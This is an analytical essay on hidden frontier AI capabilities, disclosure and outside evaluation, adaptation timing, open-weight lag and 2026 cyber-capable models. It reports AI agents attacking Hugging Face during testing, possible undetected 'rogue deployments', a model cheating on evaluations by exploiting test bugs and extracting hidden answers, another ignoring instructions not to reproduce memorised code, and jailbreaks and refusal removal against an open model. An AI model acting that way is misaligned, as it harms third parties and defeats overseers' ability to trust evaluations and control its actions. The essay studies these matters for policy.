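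Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic gave when it released Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer models that were not yet public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. The oldest had therefore been private for at least three months.

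The blogger TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks someone looking only at public models could still have argued that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had judged from outside that AI probably did not help researchers enough to explain that model. METR also believes other causes played a large part in late 2025, but it could examine the question using data Todd did not have.

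If AI progresses at about twice its old speed, a six-month gap between a model's completion and its release hides about a year of progress at the old rate. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old speed, it would hide about 8 to 18 months.

The central estimate warrants caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. The earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. METR studied only one company. Employees estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

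Reports about other unreleased models are less solid. Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, she reports that the unreleased models at both companies are far more capable than the public ones and that some employees want training to stop altogether. Outsiders can't check this comparison, but they can check some of the results, because OpenAI has published proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems, produced with the help of one of its unreleased models. In this case, the public learned that a capability existed without getting the model in any form.

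### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, Kokotajlo argued that companies would by default keep AGI secret for some months. He guessed that they already usually announced frontier capabilities three to nine months after those capabilities first appeared. He predicted that company leaders would want to avoid a public backlash and government interference while they used the AGI to build even stronger systems.

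He worried most that so few people would then check the company's work. A few dozen might have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, under pressure and with reasons to believe it was. Nobody outside could correct them if they were wrong, and even if they were right, a tiny group would control a technology that could give it unprecedented power.

Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he expected it to start a race. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that foreign spies would probably learn the secrets anyway. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

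The argument about the race is less convincing than the one about scrutiny. Even a rival that is working as hard as possible may benefit from learning which methods work. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for cutting material from METR's report. One was commercial, and the other was that details of the speed-up could become "a roadmap for others to go faster".

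Even so, Kokotajlo did not conclude that companies should publish weights. He wanted the public to know what the latest systems could do, and scientists to be able to study them, without terrorists getting copies. He proposed that companies publish their best internal test scores once those scores passed set thresholds, give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to internal models, and publish their arguments that the models were safe. In a later interview by Rodriguez and Cox, he went further and called for "total research transparency" as part of an international slowdown.

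### Comparing the remedies

Each way of closing the gap works on a different part of it.

| Remedy | Does it reveal private models? | Does it help find unknown abilities? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Only the model published | Yes, anyone can look | Nobody can recall the model |
| Hosted release | Only the model on sale | Partly, within the developer's limits | A stronger version may stay private |
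| Company disclosure | Yes, if complete | Little | Outsiders have to trust the company |
| Outside evaluation | Yes, to the evaluator | Yes, but few people can look | The company usually sets the terms |
| Incident reporting | Sometimes | Only after something goes wrong | Often too late for the first victims |

Disclosure does not make institutions act. Publishing V3's training cost, for example, did not make investors pay attention. Disclosure also can't replace practical experience with a model, because a bank can't test its fraud checks against a number on a chart. But it does let governments and banks start preparing before anyone has the weights.

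Disclosure by the company alone has a poor record so far. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, and METR thought it overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the published report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

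Outsiders learned of that understatement only because METR had inside access, which is the strongest argument for outside evaluation. But Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's November report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that its conclusions depended on missing material, but not what the material was. Trusting METR's judgement is an improvement on trusting Anthropic's, but readers still can't check the conclusions themselves.

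In an earlier exercise that covered more companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. The companies had no veto over publication, but each could have dropped out without METR disclosing it. METR also admitted that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. A law requiring access would remove much of this pressure.

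Amodei had suggested a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposed instead that the model must be available to the public for at least 90 days before it can help build its successor. This would prevent a company from building several generations of models in private. Releasing the model as a hosted product would satisfy the rule. If a model was too dangerous to release, the company would have to fix it or stop building on it. However, a company in a hurry might release a dangerous model just to start the 90-day period, and Mills's sources already fear that some models are too unsafe for the public.

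Incident reporting requires less of companies because they have to disclose only what has gone wrong. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that companies were likely to discover some faults in internal systems only after failures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that current rules for frontier AI still don't clearly separate exempt research from regulated deployment, so a company may be able to keep a working internal system exempt.

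A company also has to notice an incident before it can report it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's *Featured Research* includes an independent investigation of the incident, published on 26 August. The public therefore learned within weeks how these internal systems had behaved, but only after they had attacked another company's computers.

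## How long adaptation takes and how much time there is

A bank that hears of a dangerous capability from an outside evaluator can start preparing at once. Whether it finishes in time depends on how soon criminals get the capability and how long the bank takes to change its systems.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the time available to prepare for a dangerous capability an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can clearly foresee the capability and ends when the capability is widely available.

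Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from malicious people indefinitely. They wanted governments and companies to track advanced chips, guard model weights and build safeguards into models. Toner agrees that terrorists might use AI to attack a power grid or release a pathogen, and that current defences would not reliably stop them. But she thinks indefinite restriction would fail because a capability gets cheaper to match after it first appears, even though training the best model of the day costs more every year.

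Toner therefore separates frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government that wants to know who is building the strongest AI can watch the few companies with enormous computing clusters. A government worried about novices making smallpox has to restrict a fixed level of ability that more people can afford each year. Toner writes that something that once needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium.

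Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers and governments can postpone its end by delaying wide access for a limited time. This is why she values the usual pattern, in which companies keep frontier models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. Researchers can make the buffer start earlier with better forecasts, for example by running trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. She thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

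Many of her examples of how to use the time don't involve AI. Governments could teach infrastructure operators about the attacks they will soon face, plan the recovery from a major cyberattack, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. She stresses that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these examples only as a sketch.

Toner accepts, as EleutherAI did, that capabilities will spread whatever anyone does. But the buffer she describes exists largely because the strongest models are not open. If a developer published the weights of a frontier model on the day it finished training, defenders would have no warning beyond earlier forecasts.

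She also doubts that the buffer will always be long enough. If several threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval, she does not "particularly like our chances". Someone might find a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, or infrastructure operators might find the necessary changes too hard. Her argument covers only people misusing AI. She is less hopeful about adapting to machines more capable than people, because societies have long experience of people misusing dangerous tools but none of such machines.

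### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the economics behind the buffer. They write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training, f_h converts that money into computing operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. This has two effects. The access effect lets more people afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect gives everyone a better model for the same money. Pilz and colleagues adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data.

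The savings can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, those rates would halve the cost of a fixed capability about every six and a half months:

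1 ÷ (1/9 + 1/24) ≈ 6.5 months

A model that cost $100 million to train, the upper figure reported for GPT-4, would cost about $3 million to match 33 months later. This estimate is rough because algorithms for language models may improve at a different rate.

The richest developers benefit from the same improvements. They have also raised their spending much faster than anyone else and increasingly keep their best methods secret. So they tend to reach dangerous capabilities first, and by the time smaller groups catch up, the leaders have something better. Pilz and colleagues hope leaders can use this advantage for defence, such as by finding software flaws before people with weaker models exploit them.

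That hope depends on the field. In some tasks, performance reaches a ceiling and the leaders' advantage shrinks. Programs that read handwritten digits were already over 99 per cent accurate in the early 2000s, so better ones hardly matter. In other tasks, attack may be easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a toxin designed with one protein model, for which even a somewhat stronger model cannot easily find a cure.

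Once a model like GPT-4 is released openly, a small group needs only enough hardware to run it and no longer has to wait until it can afford to train its own. The important delay for defenders is then the open-weight lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open one.

### A simple timing model

The following model is illustrative. It counts in months from a credible forecast of a dangerous capability.

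- F is the time until somebody first demonstrates the capability.
- L is the further time until an open model has it.
- D is the time until defenders have a working defence in place.

The buffer is F + L, and the period without protection is

max(0, D − F − L)

If the first warning is the demonstration itself, F = 0. If L is four months, a recent estimate of the open-weight lag, and D is 33 months, the time from Stable Diffusion's release to the signing of the Take It Down Act, then people are unprotected for 33 − 0 − 4 = 29 months. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, it doubles about eight times in those 33 months, a roughly 300-fold increase, so models would be very different from the one that prompted the defence by the time it arrived.

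Now suppose the developer publishes the weights x months earlier, and the experience helps defenders to finish y months sooner. The unprotected period becomes

(D − y) − F − (L − x) = (D − F − L) + x − y

Publishing a model's weights earlier shortens the period in which society is exposed only if it speeds up the defence by more than the buffer time it removes. For example, if publishing immediately removes four months of buffer, the defence has to be ready more than four months sooner.

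A hosted release does not have to pass that test, because it lets people learn about the capability without shortening L. Any time it saves is a gain, as long as the developer can prevent serious misuse of its service. Supporters of early open release therefore need to show that defenders learn something extra from having the weights, and that this saves more time than releasing them early loses.

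The condition applies only where defenders would be late. Early release is safest where defenders can already make repairs quickly. For example, if L is four months, a software company that can fix a flaw within one month of the demonstration could tolerate an open release up to three months earlier.

The model leaves out a good deal. It measures months rather than harm, although one month with an AI that helps make pathogens could be worse than years with one that writes spam. It treats a defence as useless until it is complete. In the model, misuse starts with open weights, but people were misusing ElevenLabs' hosted voice generator within days. The 33 months in the example started with an open release, so in the real case L gave the victims no buffer.

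### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, the gap grew from about 7 points to 8, which is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

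There is a lot of uncertainty in these averages. Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2, but the margins of error overlap. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months in cyber capability.

The estimated lag also depends on how it is measured. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index and finds the first closed model to have reached each open model's score. By that method, the open model GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June. It matched GPT-5.4 with a score of 51, but the best closed model already scored 60. The 3.4-month lag is the relevant figure for estimating when criminals will be able to do what GPT-5.4 does, while the 9-point gap is more informative about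 how much better the defenders' tools could be.

Open models used to take longer to catch up with closed ones. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024, though R1 did not fully catch up.

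A downloadable model may still be too large for most people to run. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Four months is a more realistic estimate of the delay for a fraud ring that can rent servers, while a teenager with a gaming computer may have to wait closer to twelve.

### How fast capability grows

The usual measure of how quickly tasks get longer comes from METR, the nonprofit that studied Anthropic's research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. METR gives a model over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

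P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the model's horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the task-length horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in 35 months, or a doubling about every four and a half months. METR's first estimate of the doubling time, published in 2025, was about seven months. At that slower rate, the horizon would grow about 26-fold in 33 months rather than 300-fold, but a defence would still face much stronger models.

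The recent estimates are very imprecise. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee notes that part of the apparent acceleration may be a statistical artefact. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new values mostly fell within the old margins of error. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so METR calls horizons above 16 hours unreliable.

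Cheating also makes the measurement harder. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the tests and extracted hidden answers more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. METR estimated its time horizon at either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how those attempts were counted, and endorsed neither figure.

Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are limited to those a computer can score, that none involves other people or agents, and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of humans. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites OpenAI's internal data from June to October 2026. In that data, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart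 implied.

METR's own results now support the same conclusion for work that needs judgement. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new tests of public models for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models kept improving exponentially on some tasks, but that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

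The narrow measure may be fairly relevant to misuse. A program that breaks into a computer either works or fails, so a model can try repeatedly and check its own results. Many defences, such as drafting a workable law or persuading a hospital to replace old equipment, need the kind of judgement that METR found lacking. AI could therefore speed up some attacks more than it speeds up the response.

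### How fast institutions move

Responses to earlier technologies give a range of values for D. The last column uses the timing model with F = 0 and L = 4 to show what each delay would mean for a new capability.

| Response | Clock starts | Months taken | Unprotected months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City schools block ChatGPT | ChatGPT's launch | about 1 | 0 |
| US ruling on cloned voices in robocalls | ElevenLabs' launch | 12 | 8 |
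| Take It Down Act signed | Stable Diffusion's release | 33 | 29 |
| Act's removal duty enforceable | Stable Diffusion's release | 45 | 41 |
| EU ban on nudification in force | Stable Diffusion's release | 51 | 47 |
| US government withdraws DES as a standard | DES cracker's first win | 82 | 78 |
| Cash machines converted to Triple DES | DES cracker's first win | over 120 | over 116 |

The first response was quick but weak, since pupils could still use ChatGPT at home. Adaptation was slowest where it meant buying and replacing equipment, because an institution that understands a threat may still have to wait for a budget, a supplier and the end of a machine's working life.

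Experience with a model can shorten only some of these delays. If American legislators had understood the problem of fake nudes sooner, they could have shortened the 22 months that passed before anyone introduced the Take It Down Act, possibly by far more than four months. More familiarity with image generators would probably not have done much to shorten the debate and preparation that followed.

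So an early release could pass the test in principle. But Stable Diffusion's weights were public throughout those 22 months and did not produce a bill any sooner. The Grok affair did speed up the EU's ban, but Grok was a hosted product.

### The case that diffusion is slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think institutions have more time than these calculations suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They argue that most benefits and risks arise when people put AI to use, and that this happens slowly however quickly the models improve.

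Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can only move so fast. A hospital cannot reorganise itself around each new AI system as soon as it is released, and air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. If harm also has to pass through these stages, legislators and regulators have several chances to intervene.

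In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they reject the common view that AI is spreading at record speed, writing that "deployment is not diffusion." By diffusion they mean how much people use a capability and what for, which is narrower than its spread to everyone who could use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1 per cent of its users tried them on any given day.

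Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people no longer have the time to adjust that they had when technologies reached them gradually. Families tried the internet at work or at a friend's house and bought a computer years later, when prices had fallen. A new AI capability can reach hundreds of millions of people at once. Narayanan and Kapoor think this change has made diffusion only slightly faster, because habits and organisations still change slowly. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

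### What the adoption surveys show

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 mostly support them on how deeply organisations use AI. At the end of 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reported that 11 per cent of Americans used AI at work, a share that had recently fallen. The figure came from a Census Bureau survey of firms, weighted by employment. The decline did not last, and by the summer of 2026 the share of firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Those figures count firms, so they are not comparable with the 11 per cent.

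Other surveys find far more use, partly because their questions are broader. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports that 69 per cent of about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia used some form of AI around the beginning of 2026. But their executives used it for only about an hour and a half a week, and roughly 90 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Adoption was still rising. In Britain it went from 61 to 71 per cent in less than a year, according to Klement's *High hopes*.

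Small American businesses show the same contrast between trying AI and relying on it. A Chamber of Commerce survey reported in Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* found that 66 per cent used AI in 2026, nearly three times the share in 2023. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 owners, in which 86 per cent used AI but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their main operations. These owners had been through Goldman Sachs' training programme, so they probably do not represent small firms in general.

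About 74 per cent of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey had no formal policy on how employees could use AI. Workers often start without waiting for their employers. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that 19 per cent of workers surveyed said employees experimenting on their own had mostly driven adoption, while 11 per cent credited their organisation's guidance. Only about one in ten had been offered formal training. People can therefore pick up AI quickly while the institutions around them change little.

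### Misuse needs no institution to adopt anything

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for harms that institutions cause through their own use of AI. Before a bank can let a model approve loans, it has to buy or build the system and connect it to customers' records, and a regulator can step in before or during that work. A slower bank gives the regulator more time, and it makes little difference whether the model is open or hosted.

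Misuse can skip most of those steps. The boys in Almendralejo harmed girls using only an app and photographs of their classmates, without any school having to adopt AI first. Makers of child abuse imagery started using AI video tools in 2025, when many firms had barely begun to use AI. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Researchers ran that test, so it is evidence that criminals could carry out such attacks, not that they have.

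Slow adoption can make misuse worse, because organisations may be slow to adopt defences too. A company that takes five years to change its software will probably take about as long to install better fraud checks. In the timing model, slow institutions increase D, while L depends on developers, who can publish a new model whenever they choose. The evidence that organisations adopt AI slowly is therefore a reason to expect a longer unprotected period.

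Criminals face practical limits too. A fraud ring that can clone any voice still has to find victims, open bank accounts and move the money before someone freezes it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI had not been used to manipulate elections on the scale many people predicted. Such limits may explain why some capabilities have done less damage than their availability would suggest. They also give police and banks places to intervene that do not depend on the model. These limits offer little protection against harm that one person can do alone with a laptop, such as making a fake nude.

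## Cyber capability in 2026: restricted release first, open weights months later

Toner hoped that releasing a closed model first, with an open equivalent months later, would give society time to adapt. This sequence took place in computer security in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave selected defenders a model that could break into computers with little human help. At the end of August, the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of a model that nearly matched it on one important test. The selected defenders therefore had a head start of just under five months.

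A vulnerability is a flaw that could let an attacker into a system, and an exploit is a program that takes advantage of one. A model that finds vulnerabilities helps the software's maintainers as much as it helps attackers. A model that also builds exploits helps attackers more directly, although defenders also build them to prove that a flaw is serious.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level puzzles in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve puzzles at that level before April 2025.

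These puzzles test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to combine many. So AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

Mythos Preview took over the simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It failed on a second simulated network, designed around industrial equipment. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which took over the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the company network in 3 of 10. The newer version of Mythos Preview kept the same name, so someone who followed only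 product launches would have missed the improvement.

These networks were easier targets than a well-run company's. Nobody was defending them, they lacked common security software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model was still making progress when it reached AISI's spending limit, so an attacker with a larger budget might get further.

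### Project Glasswing

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) call Mythos Preview the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. AI was improving so fast that Anthropic expected many other models to gain this ability, which would make damaging attacks much easier. It therefore offered Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

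This was a much larger job than preparing for SATAN, which checked for only about a dozen known weaknesses. The total also shows that defenders used the head start. But the figure of 10,000 counts only the flaws they discovered. Somebody still has to confirm each flaw, the software's maintainers have to fix it, and users have to install the fix, which many organisations had not done when WannaCry struck. A fix can even help attackers by showing them where the flaw was, as in Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox.

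Defenders might also have found some of these flaws without Mythos Preview. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models, which were often more expensive and harder to get. Aisle, a company that sells AI security tools, claimed in June that its system was beating Mythos in several tests. If ordinary tools can find most of these flaws, early access helped defenders less than the total suggests, but an open model of similar ability would also help attackers less.

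### The open-weight lag in July

In July, AISI published its first public estimate of how far open models trailed closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For each, AISI looked for an earlier closed model that had performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates.

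AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest were suitable for a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest for someone with more than ten years' experience. AISI also ran the models on its simulated networks, including The Last Ones.

| Open model | Closed model it matched on short tasks | Lag | Result on The Last Ones | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
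| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |

AISI summarised these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The summary fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On the simulated attack, V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old closed model that had not been among the best at hacking even when new.

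AISI treated the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it had only a few of them. When a model stalled, AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long task. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It warned that the lag did not predict whether open models would soon repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

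The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result. It judged GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, to be about as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6 from February. Another open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, later did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser to measure how far a model gets towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, according to CAISI, while The Decoder reports an average of about 76 per cent for the leading American models.

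Z.ai announced a much stronger model within weeks. Before then, it was reasonable to expect that only defenders would have the most dangerous ability, building exploits, for some time.

### GLM-5.3

On 14 August, Z.ai said it would delay publishing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during the delay. Z.ai also reserved some sensitive exploit features for these partners, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose this control over access once the weights were public.

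Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which later wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights.

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all of its improvement came from further training. Z.ai's page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, states that its cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had deliberately let the model practise security tasks, but was surprised by how much it improved. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54 per cent on ExploitBench, up from 24 per cent for GLM-5.2.

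Testing a model as released may not show how dangerous it could become, which matters for any decision to publish weights. CAISI and AISI tested the version of GLM-5.2 that Z.ai released in June, and two months of further work made the same base model far better at building exploits. Z.ai did that work itself, and few outsiders have its training methods or computing power, but a well-funded group could try something similar with downloaded weights.

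GLM-5.3 had about 410,000 downloads in the month before 6 September, although its weights were public for only part of that month. Many of those downloads were probably automatic or repeated. With 753 billion parameters, the model is far too large to run on an ordinary computer. Tse and colleagues argue that, because of this size barrier, the risk from the largest open models comes mostly from groups with plenty of computing power and expertise. However, a criminal group can rent the hardware.

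### How close it came to the closed models

Four test results compare GLM-5.3 with closed models.

| Test | Who ran it | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | Z.ai | 84.5% | Claude Fable 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: average progress towards an exploit | Z.ai | 54.4% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 76.5% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 attempts |
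| Simulated attacks with several stages | Irregular, a security company | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 scenarios, not an identical test |

The Anthropic figures come from *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The difference of six attempts could be due to chance, so on this test GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with a model that Anthropic had announced less than five months before Z.ai published the weights. On harder tasks that Anthropic designed, GLM-5.3 fully succeeded 4 per cent of the time, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

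Other measures put GLM-5.3 further behind. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, estimated that the model lagged the leading American systems by about four months. On Irregular's scenarios, GLM-5.3 made the kind of progress that Irregular first saw in GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, in December 2025. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, there were closed models well ahead of Mythos Preview.

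Irregular's other findings are a reason to treat scores for discovering flaws with care. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs they examined, the model had partly relied on its memory of code from training. This could make a planted flaw easier to find, because the model may remember the original code, whereas a flaw that has been in a program since it was written has no clean version to compare it with. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it does not necessarily make the comparison between open and closed models unfair.

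In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to. A security team therefore also takes a risk when it gives such a model access to its network.

### Anthropic's warning and the case for publishing

Fasano and colleagues published their report on 29 September, about a month after the weights came out. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious people, because Z.ai had released it "without meaningful safeguards". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same techniques failed against the protected versions of Claude. They acknowledged that defenders could also benefit from the model.

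The comparison of safeguards matters less than it seems, because people can remove an open model's safeguards. Anthropic's researchers weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while preserving most of its ordinary abilities. Better safeguards might still have deterred casual users.

Z.ai had argued in August that an open world "must also have an open shield". Baptista and Chen of Reuters describe the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted approach. Z.ai argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to smaller security teams and open-source developers, not controlled by a few companies. It had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but people who download the model can run it without them.

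All the companies involved had money at stake. Anthropic sells access to its models, and Z.ai's are cheaper. AISI calculated that tasks both models solved every time cost $6.12 each with GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Opus 4.6. A report that calls the cheaper rival dangerous could help Anthropic keep customers. Greg Brockman, president of rival OpenAI, had already warned about open models with advanced cyber skills three days after Z.ai's announcement, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

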